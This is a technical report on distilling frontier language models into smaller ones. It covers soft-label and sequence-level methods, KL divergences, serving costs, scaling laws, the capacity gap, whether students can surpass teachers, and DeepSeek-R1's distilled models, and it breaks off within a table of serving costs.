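# Distillation of frontier AI models into smaller ones: cheaper capability and its effect on progress

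## What distillation is and what is disputed about it

Distillation is a machine learning method that trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and costs less to run, and is meant to keep most of the teacher's abilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), while working on image and speech recognition at Google, and credited Rich Caruana and collaborators with an earlier version. Developers of language models now use it to make cheaper versions of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Whether distillation also helps advance the frontier is disputed.

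A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, often many billions of them. Serving a model means running the finished model for its users.

### Soft labels and temperature

Ordinary training shows a model a text and rewards it for giving a high probability to the token that came next. Distillation in its original form replaces that single token with the teacher model's probabilities for every token, known as soft labels. The following example uses invented numbers and, to keep the arithmetic short, a vocabulary of only three tokens. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is".

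| Next token | Ordinary label | Teacher | Student | Teacher at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Sydney | 0 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

Training adjusts the student to reduce its loss, which is the cross-entropy H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ, where p is the target and q is the student's probabilities. The loss is −ln 0.60 = 0.51 with the ordinary label and 0.90 × 0.51 + 0.09 × 1.61 + 0.01 × 1.61 = 0.62 with the soft labels.

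How each loss changes the student matters more than its total. The gradient on each token's score is the student's probability for that token minus the target's. With the ordinary label, the gradient is +0.20 for both Sydney and Melbourne, so training pushes both wrong answers down equally. With the soft labels, it is +0.11 for Sydney and +0.19 for Melbourne, so training pushes Sydney down less. From this one example, the student learns that Canberra is right and that Sydney is a more natural mistake than Melbourne.

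A very confident teacher hides this information. Hinton and colleagues worked with handwritten digits, where a teacher might give one image of a 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and give another image the reverse. The ratio shows which 2s look like 3s, but numbers that small barely affect the loss. Their remedy was to divide every score z by a temperature T before converting the scores to probabilities:

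qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 2 each probability becomes proportional to its square root, which gives the last column of the table: Sydney rises from 0.09 to 0.22 and Melbourne from 0.01 to 0.07. The student trains at the same raised temperature and goes back to T = 1 for use. Where the right answers are available too, the full loss is a weighted average,

L = w · T² · H(p(T), q(T)) + (1 − w) · H(y, q(1)),

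in which y is the ordinary label and w the weight on the teacher. The factor T² is there because raising the temperature shrinks the gradients from the soft labels by 1/T², and without it every change of temperature would also change the balance between the two terms. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the ordinary label.

On the digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft labels at T = 20. Part of the large network's advantage over the plain small one came from regularization and from training on shifted copies of the images, which the small one lacked. The soft labels evidently transferred that benefit. In another test, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images,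 so it could learn about 3s only from the probabilities the large network assigned to images of other digits. After they corrected one offset in its output, the student still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

### Training on the teacher's text

A sentence is a long chain of such choices, and Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, compared two ways of distilling it, using translation models. The word-level method applies soft labels at every position of an existing text. The sequence-level method would ideally match the teacher's probabilities for whole sentences, which is impossible to compute because the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with length. Kim and Rush replaced that sum with a single sentence, and their recipe has three steps:

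1. Train a teacher.
2. Have the teacher translate the training set, using beam search, a procedure that keeps several partial translations alive and returns the best-scoring one, ŷ.
3. Train the student on those translations as if they were ordinary data, with the loss −ln q(ŷ | source).

For English to German, the teacher had 221 million parameters and scored 19.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. A student with 84 million parameters scored 17.6 when trained on human translations, 17.7 with word-level distillation added, and 19.0 with sequence-level distillation. Raising the temperature did not help in this setting; T = 1 worked best of the values tested.

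Kim and Rush also reported that the student ran ten times faster than the teacher, at 1,051 words per second against 102. In that comparison, the student picked the most likely word at each step, while the teacher ran a full beam search. When both used beam search, the student produced 182 words per second, less than twice the teacher's speed. Most of the tenfold gain therefore came from the student no longer needing beam search, and only a small part came from its smaller size.

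The sequence-level recipe needs only text from the teacher, so it works on a model that outsiders can reach only through a paid interface. Soft labels need the teacher's probabilities, and usually a shared vocabulary of tokens as well. The word "distillation" now covers both methods, which causes confusion. Quanta Magazine wrote in 2025 that distillation requires access to the teacher's internals, so an outsider could not secretly distill a closed model, but added that a student could still learn quite a bit by prompting one. In *Lecture 7* of a course on training language models, Nathan Lambert separates the technical meaning (matching the teacher's full distribution) from the colloquial one (training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs). Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* prefers the term "synthetic data" for the colloquial meaning. The smaller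 models that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained on text from its R1 model are distilled in this colloquial sense. This report uses the word in both senses.

Distillation trains a new model, whereas quantization and pruning shrink an existing one. Quantization stores parameters at lower numerical precision, and pruning sets some of them to zero. The methods can be combined. Kim and Rush pruned 80% of their best student's weights, and the resulting model had a thirteenth of the teacher's parameters and scored 0.4 BLEU lower than the teacher.

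### Forward and reverse KL divergence

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it gives different answers depending on which of the two comes first. With p for the teacher and q for the student:

- Forward KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), an average over what the teacher would write.
- Reverse KL = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ), an average over what the student would write.

Minimizing the soft-label loss also minimizes the forward KL. Lambert shows that this loss, a cross-entropy, equals the teacher's entropy (how widely it spreads probability over the options) plus the forward KL. In the Australian example, 0.62 = 0.36 + 0.26. Because the teacher is fixed, its entropy is constant, so training can reduce the loss only by reducing the forward KL.

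The direction matters when a student is too small to match its teacher exactly. In another invented example, two students both fail to match their teacher's predictions of what follows "She plays the".

| | piano | violin | spoon | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | | |
| Student that spreads out | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Student that concentrates | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

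The first student has the lower forward KL, because the second gives almost no probability to "violin", an answer the teacher gives half the time. The second has the lower reverse KL, because the first puts 40% of its probability on "spoon", which the teacher almost never says. In the standard terms, which *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) uses, forward KL is mode-covering and can leave a small student's probability spread too widely, while reverse KL is mode-seeking and can leave the student with one good answer where the teacher had several.

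On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token, usually uses reverse KL. The choice of divergence is separate from the choice of which model writes the text, and *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the two independently, using a 0.6-billion-parameter student on mathematics problems. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whichever model had written the text. Letting the student write raised entropy slightly, but the choice of divergence had two to three times as large an effect. Each result came from a single training run, so the ratio is rough. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that reverse KL can also increase entropy in some regimes, contrary to the textbook account.

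The label "forward KL" is a little misleading for Kim and Rush's recipe, which starts from forward KL over whole sentences but keeps only the teacher's top-scoring sentence. The resulting student's probability is sharply concentrated, with an average of 16.9% on its most likely translation, compared with 0.9% for the same network trained on human translations. Kim and Rush suspect this concentration is why the recipe works, because a small network then does not use parameters on translations it will never need to produce.

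### What a smaller model saves

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard estimate of the compute needed to run a model. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass (one run through the network) takes about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters. Training adds a backward pass, which takes roughly twice as many operations, for a total of about 6N per token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any given token. For these models, N counts only the active parameters.

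A teacher with 100 billion active parameters thus needs about 200 billion operations per token, and a student with 10 billion needs 20 billion. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) uses the same rule to estimate the compute needed for distillation. Under this rule, each training token takes 60 billion operations for the student and another 200 billion for the teacher that writes or scores it. The teacher uses more compute than the student unless the developer can reuse its outputs.

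The cost of serving a model depends on memory access as well as arithmetic, because a chip must fetch the parameters from memory to produce a token. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) models the time per step as the larger of the fetching time and the arithmetic time. Providers answer many users in one batch so that a single fetch serves them all. For an ordinary model and short texts, both times are proportional to the parameter count N, so a student with a tenth of the parameters costs about a tenth as much to serve.

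The proportion does not hold in two common situations. The first is a mixture of experts, where different users' tokens use different experts. By Erdil's formula, if each token uses one expert in eight and 32 users share a batch, the chip reads almost 99% of the expert parameters at every step. The amount of arithmetic then depends on the active parameters, but memory traffic depends on the total. All the parameters also have to fit in memory, so memory capacity sets the minimum hardware that can hold a model, as Ma and Patterson (2026) point out in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. The second situation is long text, because a model stores results for every earlier token, called the KV cache, and reads them back at each step. According to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), this cache, not the parameters, is the bottleneck in practically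 all commercial serving at long context. A student with a tenth of the parameters therefore saves much less than nine tenths at long context, unless its cache is smaller too.

A model's price can rise more slowly than its parameter count. Erdil cites 2024 prices for the fastest offers of two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 on standard chips. The version with 70 billion parameters cost 90 cents per million tokens and the one with 8 billion cost 20 cents, so the larger model had nearly nine times the parameters but cost four and a half times as much.

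Price per token can also be misleading, because models differ in how much they write and how often they are right. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) therefore measures cost per correct answer: the price per token times the number of tokens, divided by accuracy. If a student has a tenth of the teacher's price per token, writes three times as much and is right half as often, it costs 0.1 × 3 / 0.5 = 0.6 times as much as the teacher per correct answer. The saving is 90% per token but only 40% per correct answer.

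### Two claims about progress

The compression claim is that distillation only makes existing capability cheaper. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, from the newsletter Interconnected, states without qualification that the student "can never be more capable than the teacher model". It also suggests that tolerating some distillation might be a way to keep a competitor behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* makes the milder claim that distillation lets Chinese firms replicate some capabilities of American models at a fraction of the cost.

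This dispute matters for policy. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap between the two countries would look like if American companies deliberately slowed down. They count distillation among the ways Chinese developers derive capabilities from the United States. If the compression claim is right, distillation would add little once the leading models stopped improving, but if it is wrong, followers might keep improving.

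The progress claim is that distillation also helps to produce more capable models. It could do so by three routes.

**A student can surpass its teacher.** Kim and Rush reported a small example in 2016. Their teacher model produced many translations of each sentence, and they trained the same network on the one closest to the human translation. Its score rose from 17.7 to 19.6 without beam search and from 19.5 to 19.8 with it. Because the human translations guided the choice, the network was not learning from itself alone. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes developers training separate specialist models in mathematics, code and other fields, then distilling them into one. The combined student could be better overall than any single teacher, even if it doesn't beat each of them in its own field.

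Distillation can take less computing time than reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model on its own attempts and rewards success. RL typically gives one reward for a whole attempt, while a teacher model can score every token. According to Hugging Face, the developers of Qwen3, a family of Chinese models, reported that distillation took roughly a tenth of the computing time of RL and gave better results. A developer that uses less computing time on one stage of training can run more stages or more experiments.

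According to Erdil, developers now spend about as much on serving models as on training them, or more. Moving users from a large model to a cheaper distilled model frees chips that the developer could use for research.

Only the first of these routes contradicts the compression claim. Even if every student fell short of its teacher, distillation could still speed up progress through cheaper training or freed compute. The freed-compute route depends on what companies do with the savings and on whether lower prices increase use so much (a rebound) that no chips are left over.

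## Theory: when learning from a teacher should beat learning from data

Theory can help with two of these routes by describing when a teacher makes training cheaper and when a student can surpass its teacher. The most detailed work on cost is *Distillation Scaling Laws*, in which Dan Busbridge and colleagues, mostly at Apple, fitted a formula to 697 distillation runs.

### A formula for the student's loss

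The models in these runs had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. Students learned from soft labels alone, at temperature 1, with no weight on the token that actually came next. Busbridge and colleagues measured success by the loss on unseen text, where lower is better. They first fitted a formula for ordinary training, with N parameters and D tokens:

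L₀ = 1.22 + (3355/N^0.408 + 18186/D^0.431)^0.452

The 1.22 is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, since nobody can predict text exactly. A distilled student's loss L_S depends on the teacher's loss L_T as well:

L_S = L_T + a · b · c

- a = 1/L_T^2.549. This factor grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate.
- b = [1 + (L_T/(1.315 L₀))^11.1]^(−47). This factor works as a switch between 0 and 1. Here L₀ is the loss that the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. If the teacher is worse than that, b is near 0 and the student copies the teacher almost perfectly, errors included. If the teacher is much better, b is near 1 and the student falls well short of it.
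- c = (2243/N^0.321 + 24181/D^0.637)^0.764. This factor shrinks as the student gets more parameters or more tokens.

In the formula, the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through L_T. The formula matches the measured losses to within about 1%. For a student with 200 million parameters, it gives the following values.

| Teacher's loss | Student's loss after 4 billion tokens | Student's loss after 512 billion tokens |
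|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2.5 | 2.67 | 2.52 |
| 2.2 | 2.58 | 2.42 |
| 1.9 | 2.53 | 2.47 |
| 1.6 | 2.61 | 2.59 |
| No teacher (ordinary training) | 2.79 | 2.44 |

Compared with ordinary training, a good teacher lowers the student's loss by up to 0.26 after 4 billion tokens. After 512 billion, the best teacher in the table lowers it by only 0.02, which is within the formula's error, and the others leave the student with a higher loss. The row for 1.6 is an extrapolation, because by the formula for ordinary training, even a model with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 512 billion tokens would only get its loss down to 1.89.

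Because a, b and c are all positive, the formula can never give a student a lower loss than its teacher. Some students in the same study did beat their teachers, so this is a limit of the formula and not evidence for the compression claim. The experiments did not include training on the teacher's text, though Busbridge and colleagues expect their broad findings to hold for it. They also did not include on-policy distillation, which has its own scaling study.

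### The capacity gap

In the right-hand column, replacing a teacher at 2.2 with a better one at 1.9 makes the student worse. This is the capacity gap, which researchers had already reported many times. Busbridge and colleagues proved that it occurs in a simple mathematical setting, and a small made-up example shows why.

Suppose the truth is a sum of four patterns, each with weight 1, and the student can represent only the first. In both the teacher and the student, the squares of the weights can add up to at most 1. A teacher limited to the first pattern gives it a weight of 1, and the student copies that. A teacher that covers all four equally can give each a weight of only ½. Its error (the root of the summed squared differences from the truth) is 1.00, compared with 1.73 for the first teacher. But the first weight is now smaller because the teacher also gives weight to patterns the student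 can't represent. The student can copy only that first weight, so its error rises from 1.73 to 1.80.

Small neural networks showed the same effect whether the researchers enlarged the teacher or trained it on more data. The gap therefore depends on how well the teacher has learned the problem, which its size only partly determines.

In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) ran a newer test with 24 teachers of 0.7 to 8 billion parameters, each trained on 10 to 300 billion tokens. The student always had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens. Among the teachers with the longest training, the one with 1.7 billion parameters raised the student's average benchmark accuracy by 4.3% over ordinary training, the one with 3.8 billion by 3.5%, and the one with 8 billion by 2.8%. The pattern was much weaker on unseen text of the kind the models had trained on, where perplexity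 (the exponential of the loss) improved by 3.3%, 4.3% and 4.0%. The capacity gap looks real but modest at this scale, though benchmark averages are noisy, so I would not read much into the exact order.

Their figures also support the idea that only the teacher's loss matters. Three of their teachers, with 1.7, 3.8 and 8 billion parameters, had nearly the same perplexity (10.2, 10.3 and 10.0) and improved the student's perplexity by similar amounts (3.3%, 3.0% and 3.2%).

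The two studies disagree about whether soft labels are enough. Lu and Liu generally got better students by mixing in the ordinary next-token loss, while Busbridge and colleagues found pure distillation about as good as the best mixture. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) adds that explanations of the capacity gap developed for soft labels do not automatically apply to students trained on reasoning traces, although earlier studies have reported a gap there too.

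### Counting the teacher's cost

A fair comparison gives both methods the same compute, and the result then depends on which of the teacher's costs count. With N_S and N_T for the two models' parameters, and D_S and D_T for their training tokens, adding the teacher's own training to the earlier estimate gives a full bill of roughly

6 N_S D_S (training the student) + 2 N_T D_S (the teacher's scoring) + 6 N_T D_T (training the teacher).

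If a teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain compute budget, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that budget the advantage disappears, because a student's size limits how low its loss can go and ordinary training eventually reaches the same limit. If the developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training is at least as good at every budget. Busbridge and colleagues consider this unsurprising, since otherwise training a teacher and then distilling it would achieve a lower loss than training the student directly with the same total compute.

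They estimate that distillation takes about three quarters of the compute of ordinary training to bring a student with 500 million parameters to a loss of 2.4, and about half to bring one with 10 billion to 2.2. They label these estimates as including the teacher's training, but that contradicts their main result, so the estimates make sense only if they exclude it. The larger reduction is also for a very short training run. By the formula for ordinary training, a model with 10 billion parameters reaches 2.2 after only about 19 billion tokens, or two per parameter.

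When one teacher serves several students, distillation breaks even after T/S students, where T is the compute used to train the teacher and S is the compute saved on each student. As an invented example, suppose ordinary training of one student takes 1 unit of compute. The teacher has ten times the parameters and trains on the same number of tokens, so it takes 10 units. Suppose also that distillation halves the tokens each student needs.

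| Situation | T | S | Students needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New teacher, scores stored and shared | 10 + 1.67 | 0.5 | 24 |
| Existing teacher, scores stored and shared | 1.67 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Existing teacher, new scores for every student | 0 | 0.5 − 1.67 | Never pays |

The 1.67 is the compute needed to run the teacher once over the student's text. That text has half as many tokens as the teacher trained on, and scoring each token takes a third as much compute as training the teacher on it. In the last row, scoring alone takes more compute than training the student in the ordinary way. So when every student needs fresh scores, the plan that uses the least compute is to train a fairly small teacher for a very long time. Storing the scores avoids recomputing them but takes a lot of space, and keeping scores for only the most likely tokens made students worse unless they also trained on the real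 next token.

A developer that has already built a large model to sell, and wants several smaller ones, is well placed to benefit from distillation. So is a company that buys a rival's outputs, since it pays for the teacher's training only through the price of those outputs. In both cases, someone still has to pay the full cost of training the first strong model.

### How much survives at each size

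Loss on web text is a poor guide to which abilities a student keeps. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026) measured task performance and general ability separately while shrinking the open model Qwen3-32B. They pruned it in four steps and distilled from the original after each. The student was trained to sort financial headlines into 35 categories, with the teacher's answers as the key. Its score on this task was F1, which combines how many of a category's headlines the student finds with how often its labels are right. The tests of general ability were MMLU and MMLU-Pro, broad multiple-choice exams on which guessing scores about 25% and 10%.

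| Size relative to teacher | Parameters (billions) | Headline task (F1) | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (teacher) | 32.8 | 1.00 | 84 | 66 |
| 79% | 25.9 | 0.77 | 76 | 54 |
| 58% | 19.0 | 0.75 | 62 | 34 |
| 37% | 12.1 | 0.62 | 41 | 14 |
| 16% | 5.2 | 0.78 | 27 | 9 |

The smallest student matched the largest on the headlines, though its general knowledge had fallen to the level of guessing. The dip at 37% came from runs that varied widely, and the next round of distillation reversed it. Most of the drop from 1.00 to 0.77 did not come from compression either, since a full-size copy of the teacher scored only 0.85 after the same training.

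These numbers should not be used to predict how much ability models lose in general as they shrink. After pruning, the students trained only on headlines, so they had little chance to recover other knowledge, and each step used twice as many examples as the one before. At half the teacher's size, pruning alone cut the MMLU score to 40. Distillation on reasoning traces recovered part of the loss, while distillation on labels alone made it worse. A test on one narrow task can therefore make a small student look nearly equal to its teacher even when it is much weaker at most other tasks.

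### The information argument

The claim that a student cannot know more than its teacher has an exact form. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits that Y reveals about X. Let X be the truth about some task, M the teacher, D the text it writes and Z the student. If the student learns from D and nothing else, a theorem called the data processing inequality gives

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D) ≤ I(X; M).

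Processing can lose information about the truth but cannot add any. In *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, Li, Sun and Deng (2026) use this principle, the data processing inequality, to explain why models that train repeatedly on their own output get worse. More random sampling does not help, because random choices carry no information about the truth.

The theorem is sound, so it can fail to apply only where one of its assumptions doesn't hold. It assumes that the student receives only the teacher's text. It also treats information as available no matter how much computation it takes to extract.

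**Selected answers.** Developers often keep only the teacher's answers that pass a check, such as a program's tests or a proof checker. The verdicts S are a new source of information, and Li and colleagues show that the limit becomes

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; S | D),

where the last term is what the verdicts reveal beyond the text itself. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit. It carries 0.72 bits if one answer in five is right and the text gives no hint which, and nothing if the teacher is always right or always wrong.

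Suppose a teacher has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt and makes eight independent attempts. At least one succeeds 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). The student can then train on correct solutions to 83% of the problems, although its teacher solves only 20% on the first try. Gains should therefore be largest on problems the teacher sometimes solves, and in fields such as mathematics and code, where checking is reliable. Problems the teacher never solves should produce no gain. If the check consistently accepts the same kind of wrong answer, the student would learn that error.

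**Extra computation.** *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) challenges the other assumption with the example of AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. By the standard measure, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because the rules already determine which moves are best. But an observer with limited computation cannot work out good play from the rules, so for that observer, what AlphaZero learned is new information.

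Finzi and colleagues prove that computation can create information for such an observer. Their theorem concerns pseudorandom numbers, which are unpredictable but useless to learn from, so it does not show that the new information is useful. Their evidence for that comes from experiments with simple grid rules, where the same amount of computation produced trivial patterns under one rule, apparent noise under another and learnable structure under a third.

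A teacher can spend extra computation by answering a question many times and keeping the most common answer. If each answer to a yes-or-no question has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority of 25 answers is right about 85% of the time. A student trained on these majority answers could learn to give them at the first try, without anyone checking which are correct. But if each answer has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 15% of the time, and the student learns to make the mistake more often than the teacher does. Students should therefore be able to match what the teacher achieves with extra computation, as long as the teacher's errors are scattered rather than systematic.

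**Prior knowledge.** Most students have already trained on text of their own before they meet the teacher. If Z is the student before distillation and Z′ the student after it, the bound from Li and colleagues becomes

I(X; Z′) ≤ I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z).

The teacher's knowledge no longer limits what the student can do, because the student may know things the teacher does not. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes one way this could work, in which a weak teacher teaches an easier, specialized skill and the student combines it with harder skills from its earlier training.

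A compact condition for beating the teacher appears in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025), which builds on earlier work by Charikar and colleagues:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε).

The misfit is how much the student's answers differ from the teacher's after training, and ε is a remainder that depends on the setting. With a teacher's error of 0.30, a misfit of 0.10 and an ε of 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.24. A student that copies the teacher perfectly has no misfit, so the inequality gives no guarantee that it will beat the teacher. Disagreement helps only if ε is small, which is roughly when the student disagrees with the teacher where the teacher is wrong.

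*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified model that earlier training can let a student improve despite its teacher's errors. In this model, a student that starts close enough to the truth moves closer even when its labels come from a flawed teacher, whereas one that starts from random parameters fails even with correct labels. At distance r from the truth, the pull towards it is at least μr² − φr, where μ reflects the shape of the loss and φ limits how far the teacher's errors can distort the training signal. The proof guarantees a pull only while r is greater than φ/μ, so the student improves at first and then stalls at a point that depends on the teacher's errors.

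The theories differ on what happens if training continues. Yao and colleagues predict a plateau. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* warns that too much training on the teacher's data can make the student forget its harder skills. Busbridge and colleagues expect a larger student to fall back to its teacher's level, because with enough examples it can reproduce the teacher completely. If either of the last two theories is right, a developer that wants to keep the student ahead of its teacher has to stop early or train on something besides the teacher's output.

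## Experiments on reasoning traces: what DeepSeek-R1's students gained and lacked

In January 2025 DeepSeek applied two of these ideas by training on selected answers and starting from students that already had some knowledge. Alongside its reasoning model R1, it released six smaller models trained on reasoning traces, the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. R1's ability came mainly from RL, but DeepSeek used no RL on the students. Even the smallest still beat GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, at competition mathematics.

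### How DeepSeek made the students

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and a later revision of the same paper describe how DeepSeek built the training set:

1. Collect questions with known answers or tests, mostly in mathematics and code.
2. Have a partly trained version of R1 write several solutions to each question.
3. Keep only the correct solutions. Fixed rules judged some of them, and an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judged others against a reference answer.
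4. Discard traces that mix languages or contain long paragraphs or blocks of code.
5. Add about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks, partly reused from V3's training data.

DeepSeek then trained existing open models on the whole set for two or three passes. This is Kim and Rush's sequence-level distillation method with a filter for correct answers. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* also gives the composition of the set, which is the basis for the last column of the table below.

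| Field | Samples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |

The dataset contains about 4.3 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of what the longest runs in *Distillation Scaling Laws* used. Creating it took about 5,000 H800 GPU-hours, or $10,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. Training R1 and R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor that used RL alone, took about 142,000 GPU-hours, not counting the training of their base model.

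A partly trained version of R1 wrote these traces, rather than the finished model. DeepSeek then trained its large base model on the same 800,000 samples and gave it another round of RL to produce R1. R1 and its students therefore learned from the same text, but R1 started from a far larger model and had more RL afterwards. Any gap between their scores reflects that extra training as well as losses in distillation.

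### Scores of R1 and its students

AIME 2024 is an American high-school mathematics competition with 30 problems. GPQA Diamond has PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and random guessing would score 25%. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems. The scores are percentages, averaged over repeated attempts at each question.

| Model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
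|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| 70B student | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| 32B student | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 14B student | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| 8B student | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| 7B student | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 1.5B student | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

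The 32B student scored about nine tenths as high as R1 on AIME. The 14B student scored only three points lower than the 32B, a difference of less than one problem, but the 7B student scored another 14 points lower. The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but 16 points lower on the science questions. As the compression claim would predict, no student beat R1 on any of these tests.

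The smaller students could often find the right answer but did so unreliably. When the 7B student answered each AIME problem 64 times and DeepSeek took the most common answer, its score rose from 55.5 to 83.3, above R1's score for a single attempt. If the answers were equally long, those 64 attempts would take about 12 times as much arithmetic as one attempt by R1. Voting also raises R1's score, to 86.7.

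DeepSeek took its mathematics questions only from competitions before 2023 and removed training text that overlapped with the tests. It could not do the same for the Qwen and Llama models it started from, because other companies had already trained them.

Newer models of these sizes score higher. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports 62.5 on AIME 2024 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, seven points above DeepSeek's 7B student. *VibeThinker-3B* (2026) reports 94.3 on AIME 2026 for a model with 3 billion parameters. According to the programming site C# Corner, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B scores 94.1 on AIME 2026 and 87.8 on GPQA Diamond, where R1 scored 71.5. These models may owe their scores partly or wholly to methods other than distillation, so the results show how capable a small model can be but not how much distillation contributed.

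### Distillation compared with RL on the same model

To test whether the 32B student could have learned as much without a teacher, DeepSeek ran RL directly on Qwen2.5-32B for over 10,000 steps, using mathematics, code and science questions.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The RL run matched QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's own reasoning model of the same size, so it was not unusually weak for its time. It probably took more compute than distillation. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, or about 5 million attempts over 10,000 steps. If those attempts were as long as the average distillation sample, the model would have generated and then trained on 27 billion tokens, while the distilled student trained on only 9 to 13 billion. By the 2N and 6N rules, RL would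 then have taken three to four times as much arithmetic.

This calculation leaves out the teacher, and the advantage of distillation also depends on the training recipe. *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar comparison by the French developer Mistral, whose distilled 24B model averaged 60.7 on its tests, while the same model trained with RL alone averaged 58.9. DeepSeek's corresponding averages, which include MATH-500 (a set of mathematics problems), were 71.6 and 58.5. The distilled model led by about 2 points in Mistral's comparison and 13 in DeepSeek's, so DeepSeek's figure shouldn't serve as a general estimate of how much a teacher helps.

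RL worked less well on smaller models. DeepSeek's early runs on a 7B model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model did not meaningfully improve AIME scores, because the models' answers grew longer and more repetitive without becoming more accurate. RL did work on Qwen2-Math-7B, which reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version with ordinary instruction training. DeepSeek's distilled 7B student scored 55.5%, though it started from a newer model.

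Distillation and RL also work in sequence. In this experiment, RL on a large model produced the new ability, and distillation then transferred it to small ones. DeepSeek found that RL on the distilled students brought significant further gains, but left that stage out of the released models. It concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond existing abilities may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

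### What the students save in serving

R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that stores 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek's students are dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token. A student can therefore need far less memory than R1 but just as much arithmetic per token.

| Model | Stored parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Memory | Arithmetic per token | Arithmetic per correct AIME answer |
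|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 671 | 37 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 70B student | 70 | 70 | 10% | 189% | 216% |
| 32B student | 32 | 32 | 5% | 86% | 95% |
| 14B student | 14 | 14 | 2% | 38% | 43% |
| 7B student | 7 | 7 | 1% | 19% | 27% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.2% | 4% | 11% |

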